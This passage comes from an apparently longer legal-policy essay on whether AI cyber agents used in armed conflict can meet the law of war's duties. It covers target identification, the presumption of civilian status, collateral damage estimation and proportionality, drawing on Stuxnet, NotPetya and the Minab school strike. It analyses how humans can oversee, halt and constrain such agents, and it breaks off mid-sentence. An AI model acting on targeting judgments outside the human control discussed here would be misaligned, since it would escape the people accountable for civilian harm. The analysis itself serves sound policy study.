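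Jensen's answer is weaker on proportionality than on identification. A weapons review examines a type of weapon in its normal or expected use. It might show that a system recognises a certain kind of server 99 times out of 100, but it cannot show how much military advantage a particular attack on one of those servers will bring, because that depends on the commander's plan at the time. Jensen could reply that the machine will calculate the advantage when it attacks. The commander would then have formed a judgment about the machine but not about the attack. Article 57 does not expressly rule out this arrangement, but the arrangement fits poorly with a duty placed on the people who decide on the attack.

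### What states accept

Since 2013, governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The CCW's group of governmental experts stated in 2019 that human judgment is "essential" to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with international law. The ICRC cites this statement and a 2022 declaration by 70 states on the need for human control, judgment and involvement.

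Jensen emphasises that states disagree despite their shared vocabulary. Germany and Greece thought the law requires some human control over the selection of targets. Britain argued that direct human involvement in every detailed action may be neither practical nor desirable, and that control comes from safeguards throughout a weapon's development and use. Jensen infers from this lack of consensus that the law contains no such requirement.

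Disagreement among states is not enough to support that inference. It is good evidence that they have not created a new rule, but the ICRC claims to be interpreting an old one, and a treaty still has meaning when states disagree about how to read it. The expert group's 2019 statement doesn't settle the question in the ICRC's favor either, because a government can agree that human judgment is essential and still believe that its engineers and commanders exercised enough of it months before the attack.

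The positions had moved somewhat closer by the SIPRI workshop in November 2022. Bruun and colleagues found broad agreement that people may use autonomous functions to inform, support and carry out parts of the required judgments. The experts also agreed that the law limits this reliance, though they could not say where the limit lies, and that complying with the law requires some human agency in decisions to use force. These findings count against both a blanket ban on these functions and full replacement of the human analyst, but they came from one meeting with limited places.

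The participants also disagreed about whether the limit comes from current technology or from a legal principle about the role of humans, and for AI agents this may be the most important disagreement. Some thought that technology is the only obstacle. If so, a force could let agents judge proportionality once they are good enough, with no change in the law. But better agents would not remove a limit that comes from a legal principle. Bruun and colleagues asked states to specify which of their limits are technical and which are legal.

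Military practice partly supports both sides. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons in use attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. States evidently accept that a machine may pick targets under those conditions. They may supervise the weapons because they believe the law requires it, or as an ordinary precaution with expensive equipment that sometimes fails.

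American doctrine is moving towards less supervision. The Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. At present a human starts an action, but in a new chapter on the future of targeting the Pentagon foresees systems in which AI starts it and humans monitor it. It adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible if the official meant current systems and the chapter is about later ones, but neither is about what the law requires.

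### When an earlier judgment still counts

Even if a person must make the judgment, lawyers disagree about whether a week before the agent acts, for example, is too early to make it. One view at the SIPRI workshop was that a judgment stays valid only if it is "reasonably temporally proximate to an attack". The United States and Britain hold that people can exercise judgment further in advance if the technology and the circumstances allow. Bruun and colleagues observe that supporters of this view have not yet explained how far in advance is acceptable.

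A number of hours would be a poor answer anyway. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation, they are arguably no longer carrying out the commander's decision, which was to attack a group in a known place.

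Judgments about computers can become outdated in the same way or last much longer. If analysts confirm on Monday that a server supports air defence, and the same machine still has the same job and users on Friday, the approval still applies to the attack. But if the network's owner reassigns the server's address to a clinic on Wednesday, the approval does not apply to the machine now at that address, even an hour after the change. An approval's reliability depends on whether the facts behind it still hold and whether anyone would find out if they did not.

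An agent can check some of those facts itself by comparing the hardware, software and address with the target file, and it can stop when they differ. It is much less able to detect a change outside the network, such as the ceasefire talks in the earlier example.

The ICRC argues that instructions issued in advance are never sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues after launch. Jensen mostly agrees, and writes that autonomous cyber systems must be able to cancel an attack based on outside evidence or evidence they develop themselves. But he would accept the machine detecting the evidence and cancelling the attack itself, whereas the ICRC wants designers to let a person monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time.

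Article 57 requires attackers to cancel an attack when it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. If only the agent has seen the hospital's booking system, it is debatable whether anything has become apparent to anyone with a legal duty. Jensen cites Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who observe that attackers have been unable to recall their projectiles since the first thrown rock. That is a fair reply about missiles, but it fits an agent less well, because an agent may spend days in a network rather than seconds in the air, and its designers can usually make it pause and report. The ICRC adds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible.

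Planners come closest to satisfying both readings if they assess the harm, give the agent a list of recently validated targets, and have a working way to stop it. An agent that chooses unlisted targets by itself would be lawful only if Jensen's reading is right and the agent can do the analysis as well as that reading demands. Neither reading requires a person to approve every action while the operation runs.

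All of this concerns attacks. Operations that fall short of an attack are still subject to the duty of constant care. The Tallinn Manual interprets this duty as requiring "situational awareness at all times" in cyber operations, not only during preparation. Jensen would let the autonomous system exercise this care, but the manual refers to the individuals involved in planning and execution.

### American policy leaves cyber tools out

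Governments also set their own policies on autonomous weapons. The main U.S. policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities".

The exclusion also exempts cyber agents from several other requirements in the U.S. Department of Defense directive, besides the one on human judgment. The weapons it covers must undergo realistic testing against opponents who adapt. Operators must have clear information about what the system is doing and clear procedures for switching it off. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces receive them.

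One of the directive's requirements closely resembles runtime approval. A covered weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. For example, a drone that cannot finish within its permitted area must stop or ask an operator. The directive does not require this of a cyber agent that has worked through all its approved addresses, although the agent's commander may.

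The law of war and the Joint Chiefs' guidance on legal advice still apply. The U.S. Department of Defense's AI principles, adopted in a separate memorandum in 2020, cover the department's AI generally and require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Classified rules for cyber operations may fill other gaps. NSPM-13 governs how approval is delegated, not how a tool must behave after approval.

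Extending the directive to cyber agents would not by itself settle which judgments a person must make. "Appropriate" has no fixed definition. According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the circumstances. The testing and senior reviews are more concrete, and would force someone to ask, before an agent entered service, what it does when it meets a system nobody approved.

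The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The memorandum dates from 5 June, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), so the deadline fell on 3 September. The update was still pending in late July. It is unclear whether the department has issued it since, and whether a new version would keep the exclusion for cyberspace. The White House wanted the annual reviews to keep up with AI's capabilities and to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and operational authorities. An agent in a foreign network raises both concerns, but the department could address them only for drones and missiles and keep the exclusion.

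### The talks at the United Nations

A treaty could replace some of this argument with agreed limits. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly called on states to finish negotiating binding rules by 2026. The expert group under the CCW was still discussing draft text in 2025, including how to define the weapons. According to Just Security, the main goals remained unmet in July 2026, largely because governments could not agree on a definition. The convention's next review conference was due that November.

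The talks concern "lethal" autonomous weapons, and a cyber operation that locks staff out of a server is not lethal in any ordinary sense. A treaty limited to lethal autonomous weapons would not cover most cyber agents, though it might cover one that attacks a hospital's power supply.

The ICRC's proposals leave room for dispute about whether they cover cyber agents. In a 2019 text that Jensen quotes, the ICRC applied its demand for human judgment to AI in "physical or cyber-weapon systems". In the newer paper, it defines an autonomous weapon by sensors that measure things such as heat, movement, weight or electromagnetic signals. An agent in a network finds its targets by reading configuration files and user names. Electromagnetic signals carry those too, but a government that wanted to keep its cyber agents outside the treaty could easily argue that the drafters meant signals such as radar.

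## Can the right target be identified in advance?

Positive identification covers two questions that planners have to keep separate when they write an agent's tasking: whether the agent has reached the intended system, and whether that system is still a lawful target. An agent can often confirm the system's identity from inside a network by comparing serial numbers, configuration files and user names with the target file. It has much less evidence about lawfulness, which depends on what people are using the system for at the time.

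Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A military radar qualifies by nature. Most of the computers that a cyber force wants to reach are ordinary office or data-centre machines that qualify through use, which their owners can change within hours. Suppose an army gives an old maintenance server to a clinic, and the clinic doesn't delete the old files. An agent that arrives the next week would find the right serial number, operating system and folders of radar manuals, and would correctly identify the machine its planners meant, even though it now belongs to the clinic.

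### How an identification goes out of date

A network address is the easiest identifying feature to write into a tasking, but it is among the least durable. Many networks assign an address to a machine for a limited time and then reassign it to another. Cloud companies do the same with their customers, so an address a military contractor used in the morning may belong to a shop by the evening.

Virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, cause a different difficulty. One physical computer can run dozens of them, and administrators can copy a virtual machine or move it to other hardware while it is running. A copy may keep the original's name, settings and files, so an agent that looks for these features cannot easily tell a live air-defence server from the copy that a contractor keeps for training new staff. The physical computer's serial number is not much help, because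 the target may have moved and that computer may now be running somebody else's virtual machines.

With shared hosting, a company keeps the websites or mail accounts of many customers on one server, often behind a single IP address. If the target is one customer's account, the address may stay correct for years and still identify only the hosting company. The planners of Operation Glowing Symphony listed accounts and avatars as well as IP addresses. For material on rented servers, an account identifies the intended target more exactly than an address does.

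A dual-use system can pass every test of identity and be in military use on the day of the attack while civilians also depend on it. For example, a hospital's booking system may run on the same machine as an air-defence server. Harm to those civilians is weighed in the proportionality judgment. Identification is difficult because the mix of users changes. If the military users leave, the machine may look much the same, except that a few accounts are inactive.

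Planners can slow this decay by choosing better features. Some servers hold a cryptographic key that proves their identity to users, and a matching key is much stronger evidence than a matching address. Planners can also require several features to match at once. Both measures help only with identifying the server, and neither shows who relies on it this week.

### A target list and a target description in numbers

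A target list and a target description go wrong in different ways, as a calculation with hypothetical figures shows.

Suppose planners put an address on a target list, and each day there is a 2% chance that the network's owner reassigns it. The probability that the address still belongs to the same machine after *n* days is 0.98 to the power *n*, which is 0.87 after a week and 0.55 after 30 days. If the list holds four such addresses and the changes are independent, the chance that all four are still valid after 30 days is about 9%.

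This risk is easy to reduce. If someone confirms the address an hour before the agent acts, the chance that it changes hands in that hour is less than one in a thousand, assuming the same rate of change.

Suppose the planners write a target description instead. The network has 2,000 systems, of which 4 are true targets. The description matches 99% of the true targets and 0.5% of the other systems. An agent that attacked every match would hit, on average, 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 true targets and 0.005 × 1,996 = 9.98 other systems. The precision, meaning the share of matches that are correct, is 3.96 divided by 13.94, or about 28%.

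The description does badly because targets are rare. With the same description and the same 4 targets, the result depends almost entirely on how many other systems the agent looks at:

| Systems searched | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.96 | 0.18 | 96% |
| 2,000 | 3.96 | 9.98 | 28% |
| 20,000 | 3.96 | 99.98 | 4% |

To reach 90% precision in the network of 2,000 systems, planners would need a description that wrongly flags only about one system in 4,500. They would struggle to measure such a low rate, because a test on a few thousand civilian systems might produce one false match or none. Narrowing the search to 40 systems would help more than most improvements to the description.

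Wrong matches are also likely to cluster. A description that identifies air-defence units by their software will flag civil airports that bought the same software, so all ten wrong matches could belong to one airport.

Unlike a description, a list limits how many wrong targets an agent can hit. If an agent acts once on each of four outdated addresses, it can hit at most four wrong machines, though each may have many users. But a list can't include a target that nobody knew about, and an adversary who moves servers every week can make it useless. These weaknesses are the main military argument for using descriptions, and a good one.

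Planners can get some of the benefit of both methods by having the agent act only if the machine at a listed address also matches the description. With an address that is 30 days old, the agent will act on the right machine in about 54% of cases and on a wrong one in about 0.2%, and otherwise it will do nothing. These figures assume that a replacement machine is no more likely to match than any other, which is optimistic because organisations often give an old server's address to a newer server of the same type. The clinic with the radar manuals could also pass both tests.

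### Stuxnet as an encoded identification

Stuxnet's makers specified its target in the code in advance, and public evidence suggests that this worked. The damaging function activated only on the particular configuration of industrial equipment that ran the centrifuges in the Iranian enrichment plant. The program spread far beyond the plant, to computers in other countries whose owners had nothing to do with enrichment, but there is no well-documented case of it damaging equipment anywhere else.

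People can specify a target's identity precisely in advance when it has a rare enough fingerprint. In this case the fingerprint was also strong evidence of current use, because equipment arranged in that way has hardly any purpose besides enriching uranium and was unlikely to be converted to another use unnoticed. The code could recognise the plant, but only people could have judged whether the plant's role would have made it a military objective (there was no acknowledged armed conflict at the time).

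Ordinary servers seldom have a fingerprint as distinctive as that of Stuxnet's target, so Stuxnet is a poor precedent for most of what a cyber agent would do. It is also a single case, and we can't estimate a failure rate from one success.

Stuxnet's makers carefully identified the systems it would damage, but this did not limit where it spread, so it reached a great many machines that nobody had identified. An agent with the same kind of tasking could identify its final target exactly and still take little care with the systems it passed through on the way. It would also be less predictable than Stuxnet if it judged for itself whether it had found the target. Planners could avoid that by putting a fixed test in separate software that the agent cannot change.

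### What a force knows beforehand

Cyber Command's first chief AI officer, Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, put the case for encoding in April 2026, when he was asked about the worry that AI might misidentify civilian infrastructure. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, he said that if the command trained a model to hack an entire country, "we know going in about hospitals, schools and so on". The command knows what it must and must not do, he went on, and then proves that the model does as it should. He thought existing military rules covered the risk. (Novotny has since left the post to Ronzelle Green, according to The Record's *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*.)

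Deciding in advance which targets are off limits has several advantages. Hospitals and schools rarely move, and many are on public maps. Staff can compile a no-strike list months ahead, with lawyers present and time to debate, which is better than leaving the question to a tired operator during an operation. They can then put listed systems in a test network and check whether the agent leaves them alone.

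The weak point in Novotny's statement is "we know". On 28 February 2026, two months before Novotny spoke, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children, though Iranian state media gave a higher figure. This was a physical strike, and most of what follows comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon had still not released its investigation in October and planned to hold it until after the midterm elections.

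On these accounts, the force had the right location but an outdated record of what was there. Satellite images showed the school and a military base as one compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence and a separate entrance divided them, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the change in 2019. But the analyst's software had no link to the official targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

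That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and American doctrine makes it the national source for both target lists and no-strike lists. One list may therefore not catch errors in the other. If the database still records a school as a naval facility, the mistake can both put the building on the target list and keep it off the no-strike list, in which case an agent that compared the two lists would find no conflict.

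Keeping such records current takes a lot of work. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old, a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg (republished in the Los Angeles Times). When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, analysts began updating several thousand outdated targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. Most of these targets were places a satellite can photograph. A map of a country's networks would have far more entries, and they would change much faster.

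Planners who know every hospital building in a country can still miss computers that the hospitals need, because a hospital may keep its patient records on a rented machine in another city, under the name of a hosting company. A target description also performs worst when the search covers an entire country, because a false-positive rate of just 0.5% produces about 5,000 wrong matches in a search of a million systems.

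People made the decisions at Minab, though, so the strike is not simply evidence against encoding. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained alerts about records in need of re-verification, and that commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly. A rule in an agent's tasking such as "take no action on a record older than 30 days" would have been harder to ignore. But if most records are old, such a rule stops most of the campaign, and the people in a hurry will decide whether to relax it.

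Relying on software to notice stale or inconsistent intelligence can make matters worse. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that Central Command staff apparently expected Maven, Palantir's AI-assisted targeting system, to identify such intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The same misunderstanding could easily arise when planners give an agent a target list. Analysts may assume that the agent will check each entry on arrival, while the agent's designers assume that the analysts have already done so.

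Some targeting experts would like software to compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Planners could run a similar check on networks that have public registration records. It would catch some mistakes, mostly where a civilian owner is listed in the records.

In fairness, Novotny was giving a short interview, and in it he also ruled out releasing a tool with no human in the loop. He may have been counting on people to catch what the map leaves out.

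### Doubt about civilian status

Analysts will often still have some doubt after all this checking. Article 52(3) of the Protocol protects objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as places of worship, homes and schools. An attacker who is unsure whether the enemy has put one of them to military use must presume that the enemy has not. Article 50 has a similar rule for people.

In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts interpret the rule on objects as excluding things not ordinarily devoted solely to civilian purposes, such as installations, means of transport and communication facilities. The rule also applies only where doubt exists, and Britain applies it only where the doubt is "substantial". Norway's manual weighs the doubt against the importance of the attack.

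The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and the first edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, in 2015, denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The Defense Department reversed that position in July 2023. Caroline Krass, its general counsel at the time, described the new position in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* as a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. No later revision is publicly known. The American presumption covers every kind of object, including servers, and applies from the start, even if no doubt has arisen. Nasu and Watts object to this breadth.

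The manual does not quantify how much information overcomes the presumption. According to a commentary by Bill Boothby, who co-wrote a book-length assessment of the manual, commanders must honestly and genuinely believe that the target is a military objective, and they must have taken feasible steps to verify it (Articles of War, *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, 2023). Speculation is not enough, but some doubt does not necessarily rule out an attack. What counts as reasonable varies with the time available, the military advantage and the risks to civilians and friendly forces. In another post in the series, a lawyer who had advised on targeting under the old text complained that legal advisers now cannot tell a commander what degree of certainty is required.

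Planners who want an agent to apply the presumption have to write down a threshold or let the agent decide for itself. A fixed threshold, such as acting only when the agent is 95% confident, replaces a standard that varies with the stakes. A force may adopt one as a matter of policy if it is strict enough. But the 95% must also be accurate in the network where the agent is working. The description from the earlier arithmetic would be right in 99.5% of its matches in a laboratory test with equal numbers of targets and non-targets, but in only 28% of its matches in the network of 2,000 systems. Commanders who saw only the laboratory result could honestly trust a match and be badly wrong. Once they know the 28% figure, they can't honestly treat a match alone as an identification.

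Nasu and Watts ask whether higher authorities can overcome the presumption on behalf of the soldiers who carry out an attack. For a target list, the answer needs to be yes, because in deliberate targeting the operator relies on the board's finding. With a target description, however, the board has made no finding about the particular system. Boothby suggests provisionally that with automated defences the duty of good faith falls on those who buy, test, install, activate and monitor the system, as well as on its commanders. That is sensible, but people can test a description in good faith without holding any belief about a particular server.

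An American objection to the treaty's rule is much weaker for a cyber agent. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, the U.S. delegation warned that a soldier risking his life could not be expected to presume that doubtful objects are civilian. When an agent waits, its operators' lives are not at risk. They may lose their access, and the delay will sometimes endanger people elsewhere, but there will often be time to check the target again.

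### The second server

The unlisted server in the hypothetical operation seems to do the same job as the air-defence unit's maintenance server. But the tasking contains nothing to compare it with, so someone has to judge from scratch whether it is a lawful target.

The treaty's rule on doubt may not protect a maintenance server, because such a server is not clearly "dedicated to civilian purposes" in the way a school is. If communication facilities fall outside the rule, a maintenance server might too. The duty to verify targets applies either way, and under the American manual the server is protected until the information indicates otherwise.

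Suppose the second server runs the same software and matches a target description. On the illustrative figures, the probability that it is a true target is 28%. Suppose the agent then sees it exchanging data with the unit's radars, and such traffic is 20 times as common among true targets as among false matches. The odds that the server is a true target rise from about 4:10 to about 8:1, a probability of 89%.

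That is a big improvement, but it depends on the figure of 20, which would probably be a guess in a real operation. It also ignores the most likely mistake, which is to confuse a civil air-traffic centre with the target. Such a centre could run similar software and exchange data with military radars, since both track the same aircraft. These exchanges are nearly as common among such centres as among true targets, so the agent learns very little from seeing them.

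The server may also be a training copy, or a decoy that the enemy set up to attract intruders. It may be an idle spare, which could be a military objective through its purpose, meaning its intended future use. Nasu and Watts note that the treaty's presumption covers only doubts about use. The agent can collect evidence on all of these possibilities, but the deciding fact may be in a contract or contingency plan that is not on any machine it can reach.

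The planners can still decide in advance what the agent does when it finds an unlisted system. A rule to leave such systems alone and report them turns the presumption of protection into a default that software can follow. Analysts can then treat the reported server as a dynamic target, but the attack on the first server may achieve little in the meantime.

They could also approve a target description for a small, closed group, such as any machine in the unit's own part of the network that takes over the listed server's work. If that part holds 40 systems and 4 are true targets, the table gives a precision of 96%, and a commander might reasonably approve the description before the operation. But the analysts would first have to establish that all 40 systems belong to the unit and that no civilian depends on them, and they could get this wrong, as they did when they recorded the first server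 as a standalone machine although it shared hardware with a hospital.

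## Can proportionality be worked out beforehand?

Even when planners have found the right server and established that it is a lawful target, Article 51 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking it if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Planners therefore have to forecast both the harm and the advantage. Gill (2021), in *International humanitarian law applied to cyber-warfare*, describes the standard as that of a reasonable commander acting in good faith on the information reasonably available at the time. An attack may therefore have been lawful even if it caused far more civilian harm than expected, or unlawful even if it harmed nobody.

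The rule matters only when an attack on a military objective is likely to affect civilians. A commander striking a radar in an empty desert has no civilian harm to weigh, and a deliberate attack on civilians is a war crime whatever advantage it brings. Gill also points out that "excessive" does not mean "extensive", so a large amount of harm can be lawful if the advantage is large enough, and even a small amount can be excessive if the attack achieves next to nothing.

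### Two forecasts with no common unit

A proportionality assessment compares civilian deaths, injuries and damage to buildings with military gains, such as bombers getting through or the enemy losing the use of a bridge for a week. The Protocol gives no rate for converting one into the other. It also gives no rate for combining different kinds of civilian harm, though a commander may have to add three injuries to a wrecked bakery.

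Military advantage also depends on what the commander is trying to do. Disabling the same air-defence server for six hours is worth a great deal on the night of an air raid and almost nothing the day after.

Judging proportionality would still be difficult with better forecasts. A planner who knew that an attack would cut off a town's water for two days and delay an enemy brigade by three hours would still have to decide whether the harm was excessive. Many cases are easy. Hardly anyone would defend blacking out a hospital to disable one soldier's phone, and planners could easily write a rule against it. But in less clear cases, experienced commanders disagree, and no measurement would show which of them is right.

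### How staff estimate the harm from a bomb

American forces prepare extensively before a commander makes this judgment about a physical strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the public version of their method, starts from five questions. Have we positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method reduce the harm? How many civilian casualties do we expect? Would the harm be excessive, and does the decision have to go to a higher commander? The first four require facts and forecasts, and only the last requires the proportionality judgment.

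Analysts work through up to five levels. For each weapon, a table gives a collateral effects radius, the distance within which the risk to civilians is higher than the method accepts. The analyst marks out the area within that distance of the target. If it contains no civilian objects, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops, but the force must then keep to the weapon and conditions the analyst assumed. Otherwise, the analyst goes to the next level, which usually assumes a more suitable weapon or tighter restrictions and so produces a smaller area.

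At the first three levels, analysts accept a chance below 10% that an unprotected person standing in the open would be seriously wounded. At the fourth level, they look at nearby buildings instead and accept less than 1% structural damage from the blast. At the fifth, they estimate casualties from tables of how many people usually occupy each kind of building by day, in the evening and at night. Dual-use targets always go to the fifth level.

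The Joint Chiefs of Staff call collateral damage estimates "perishable" and warn commanders against treating them as an exact science. Staff should not use images more than 90 days old, though a commander can extend that to 180 if nothing seems to have changed. The method leaves out passing cars and pedestrians, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions. It also cannot help much when the force has the wrong target, which the Joint Chiefs say is how most collateral damage incidents happen. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), likewise presents its own method as a tool to support decisions.

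In March 2017, an American aircraft bombed a building in west Mosul to kill two Islamic State snipers on the second floor. The bomb also set off explosives that the group had planted, and more than 100 civilians died, according to a Pentagon report cited by the trade newspaper Defense Daily. The officer who approved it didn't know the civilians were there. The investigating general concluded that if he had known, his proportionality assessment would have been "drastically different" and he would have refused to approve the strike. Most of the harm came from that secondary explosion, which the method for estimating collateral damage does not cover.

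### A threshold picks the decision-maker

Under the 2015 rules, the orders for an operation could include a casualty cutoff value. If estimated casualties exceeded it, the strike needed approval from higher up, unless orders had already delegated that approval.

The cutoff determines who decides on an attack, and that person still has to weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage. If the cutoff is five deaths, an attack expected to kill six civilians may still be lawful because the target is important enough, while killing four to destroy one empty truck could well be excessive and therefore unlawful.

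Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who was a deputy commander in the campaign against the Islamic State, described to Defense Daily how the cutoffs worked in practice. They varied with the target, from zero for a low-level commander to 30 for Osama bin Laden. When Gersten expected to exceed a cutoff, he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a higher one. Gersten said Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. This is one officer's recollection, but it suggests that the decision was left to the officer who had asked for approval.

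Gersten traced the cutoffs to October 2001, when a military lawyer stopped a drone strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because nobody could prove that the four people around him were bodyguards. By this account, commanders then wanted to agree on a number beforehand to end such arguments. So at least some of the people behind the cutoffs hoped that a number would settle proportionality, although it could not do so under the Joint Chiefs' method.

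The Pentagon says it stopped using cutoff values in 2018 because it found them neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, disagreed because he saw strong evidence that lower cutoffs led to less civilian harm. Both could be right, because a cutoff can be a poor measure of proportionality and still reduce harm by making people stop and think. The instruction that replaced the 2015 version is classified, so it is hard to say what thresholds American commanders work under now.

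A threshold also depends on the accuracy of the estimate it is compared with. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, said that his team used old census figures and that the military does not check predicted deaths against actual ones. The Pentagon said that compiling statistics on the accuracy of a single estimation tool is generally impractical because so many factors affect civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who helped write a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said the military needs such statistics because predicted and actual harm differ. If actual deaths are usually twice the estimate, a limit of ten in practice allows about 20, and putting the limit into software would not correct the error.

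### Networks have no blast radius

In a network there is no obvious place to draw the circle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff excluded cyber operations from the five-level method in 2015 and acknowledged that no joint alternative existed. They told commands to work with Cyber Command to develop a repeatable method based on the same five questions. They also observed that a thousand miles of distance may matter less than the number of links to the next system or similarities in the code. Romanosky and Goldman (2016) similarly write in *What Is Cyber Collateral Damage?* that damage from physical weapons is usually easier to assess than damage from cyber operations, because people understand physical weapons well and agree on the definitions.

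Much of the harm from a cyber operation is indirect, because stopping one system can cause others that depend on it to fail. A simplified calculation shows why this harm is hard to forecast. Suppose every system has three others that depend on it, and each of these has a 20% chance of failing when the first one does. One failure then causes 0.6 further failures on average, each of which causes another 0.6, and so on. The expected total, including the first, is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 systems.

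If the chance is 30% instead, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 systems. At 35%, each failure causes slightly more than one other on average, and the failures may continue until there are no more systems to affect. An analyst would struggle to tell 20% from 35% in a foreign network, yet 20% means a small disruption and 35% could mean a very large one. Real networks have backups and staff who intervene, so the formula is only a rough guide. But a failure that spreads through dependent systems won't necessarily weaken as it spreads, the way a bomb's effects weaken with distance.

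NotPetya is the usual example of harm that spread much too far. In June 2017, attackers hid this malicious program in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. It copied itself from machine to machine without further instructions and made the data on them unusable. Companies with an office in Ukraine soon found it in their networks elsewhere. The Danish shipping company Maersk expected to lose $200 million to $300 million. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, *Wired*, 2018) reported a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative, reports suggest that the program also harmed Russia, though nobody had measured how much.

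NotPetya shows how large the harm can get, but it is weak evidence of how likely such harm is. The same source notes that most cyber operations have so far had limited unintended effects. NotPetya's makers also designed it to spread by itself, and a force could forbid its agent to use self-spreading code. A planner still has to estimate the small chance of a very bad outcome from few past cases.

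### Does lost service count as harm?

Before staff can forecast the harm, they have to know what to include. States and lawyers disagree about which cyber operations are "attacks", to which the proportionality rule applies, and about which effects of an attack count as civilian harm under that rule. Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann (2020), in *Twenty years on*, list both the meaning of "attack" and the protection of civilian data among the issues that remain controversial.

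The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence. Under the Tallinn Manual, as Gill explains it, a cyber operation is an attack only if physical damage, injury or death is intended or reasonably foreseeable. Most of the manual's experts thought a serious loss of function could also qualify if it requires replacing physical components. Interrupting civilians' email or bank transfers would usually count as an inconvenience, even if it disrupted daily life considerably.

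Data raises a similar problem, because it has no physical properties. Destroying a hospital's patient records would be an attack, since patients would probably suffer. But erasing a country's birth and property records, or permanently locking people out of their bank accounts, might not be. Gill calls such consequences potentially far-reaching and thinks a severe enough loss of data is arguably an act of violence, but he says this is probably not binding law at present.

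Views differ on which cyber effects count as an attack or as collateral damage. The ICRC considers it an attack to disable a computer, whatever the method. France said in 2019 that an operation can be an attack if it stops a system from providing its service, even temporarily. Israel's deputy attorney general said in 2020 that loss of function alone does not make an operation an attack, and that only tangible things are objects. *Understanding Cyber Collateral Damage* (Romanosky and Goldman, 2017) argues that unintended effects on data alone can be collateral damage.

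This dispute could determine whether the proportionality rule applies to the hypothetical operation against the air-defence unit. The plan is to make the server unavailable for six hours without breaking it. France would probably consider that an attack, so the rule would require the commander to weigh the hospital's lost bookings. The Tallinn majority probably would not consider it an attack unless patients might come to physical harm. Two staffs with the same facts could therefore count the civilian harm as several hundred hours of lost service or as zero.

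A force can decide what to count as damage before lawyers agree. In 2015, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told American analysts to treat effects as damage even if they occur entirely within cyberspace. This instruction applied to estimates and left the legal question open. Planners can likewise tell an agent to count every hour of lost civilian service and every deleted civilian file. They can settle this in full before the operation because it does not depend on anything the agent will find.

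### The likeliest outcome and the expected harm

Suppose the force has decided to count lost service, and a commander has approved a limit of 40 user-hours, where a user-hour is one civilian without the service for one hour. Analysts think the likeliest result of the operation is 10 user-hours. They also see a 5% chance that the failure will spread and cost 1,000. The expected harm, meaning the average over many operations like this one, is

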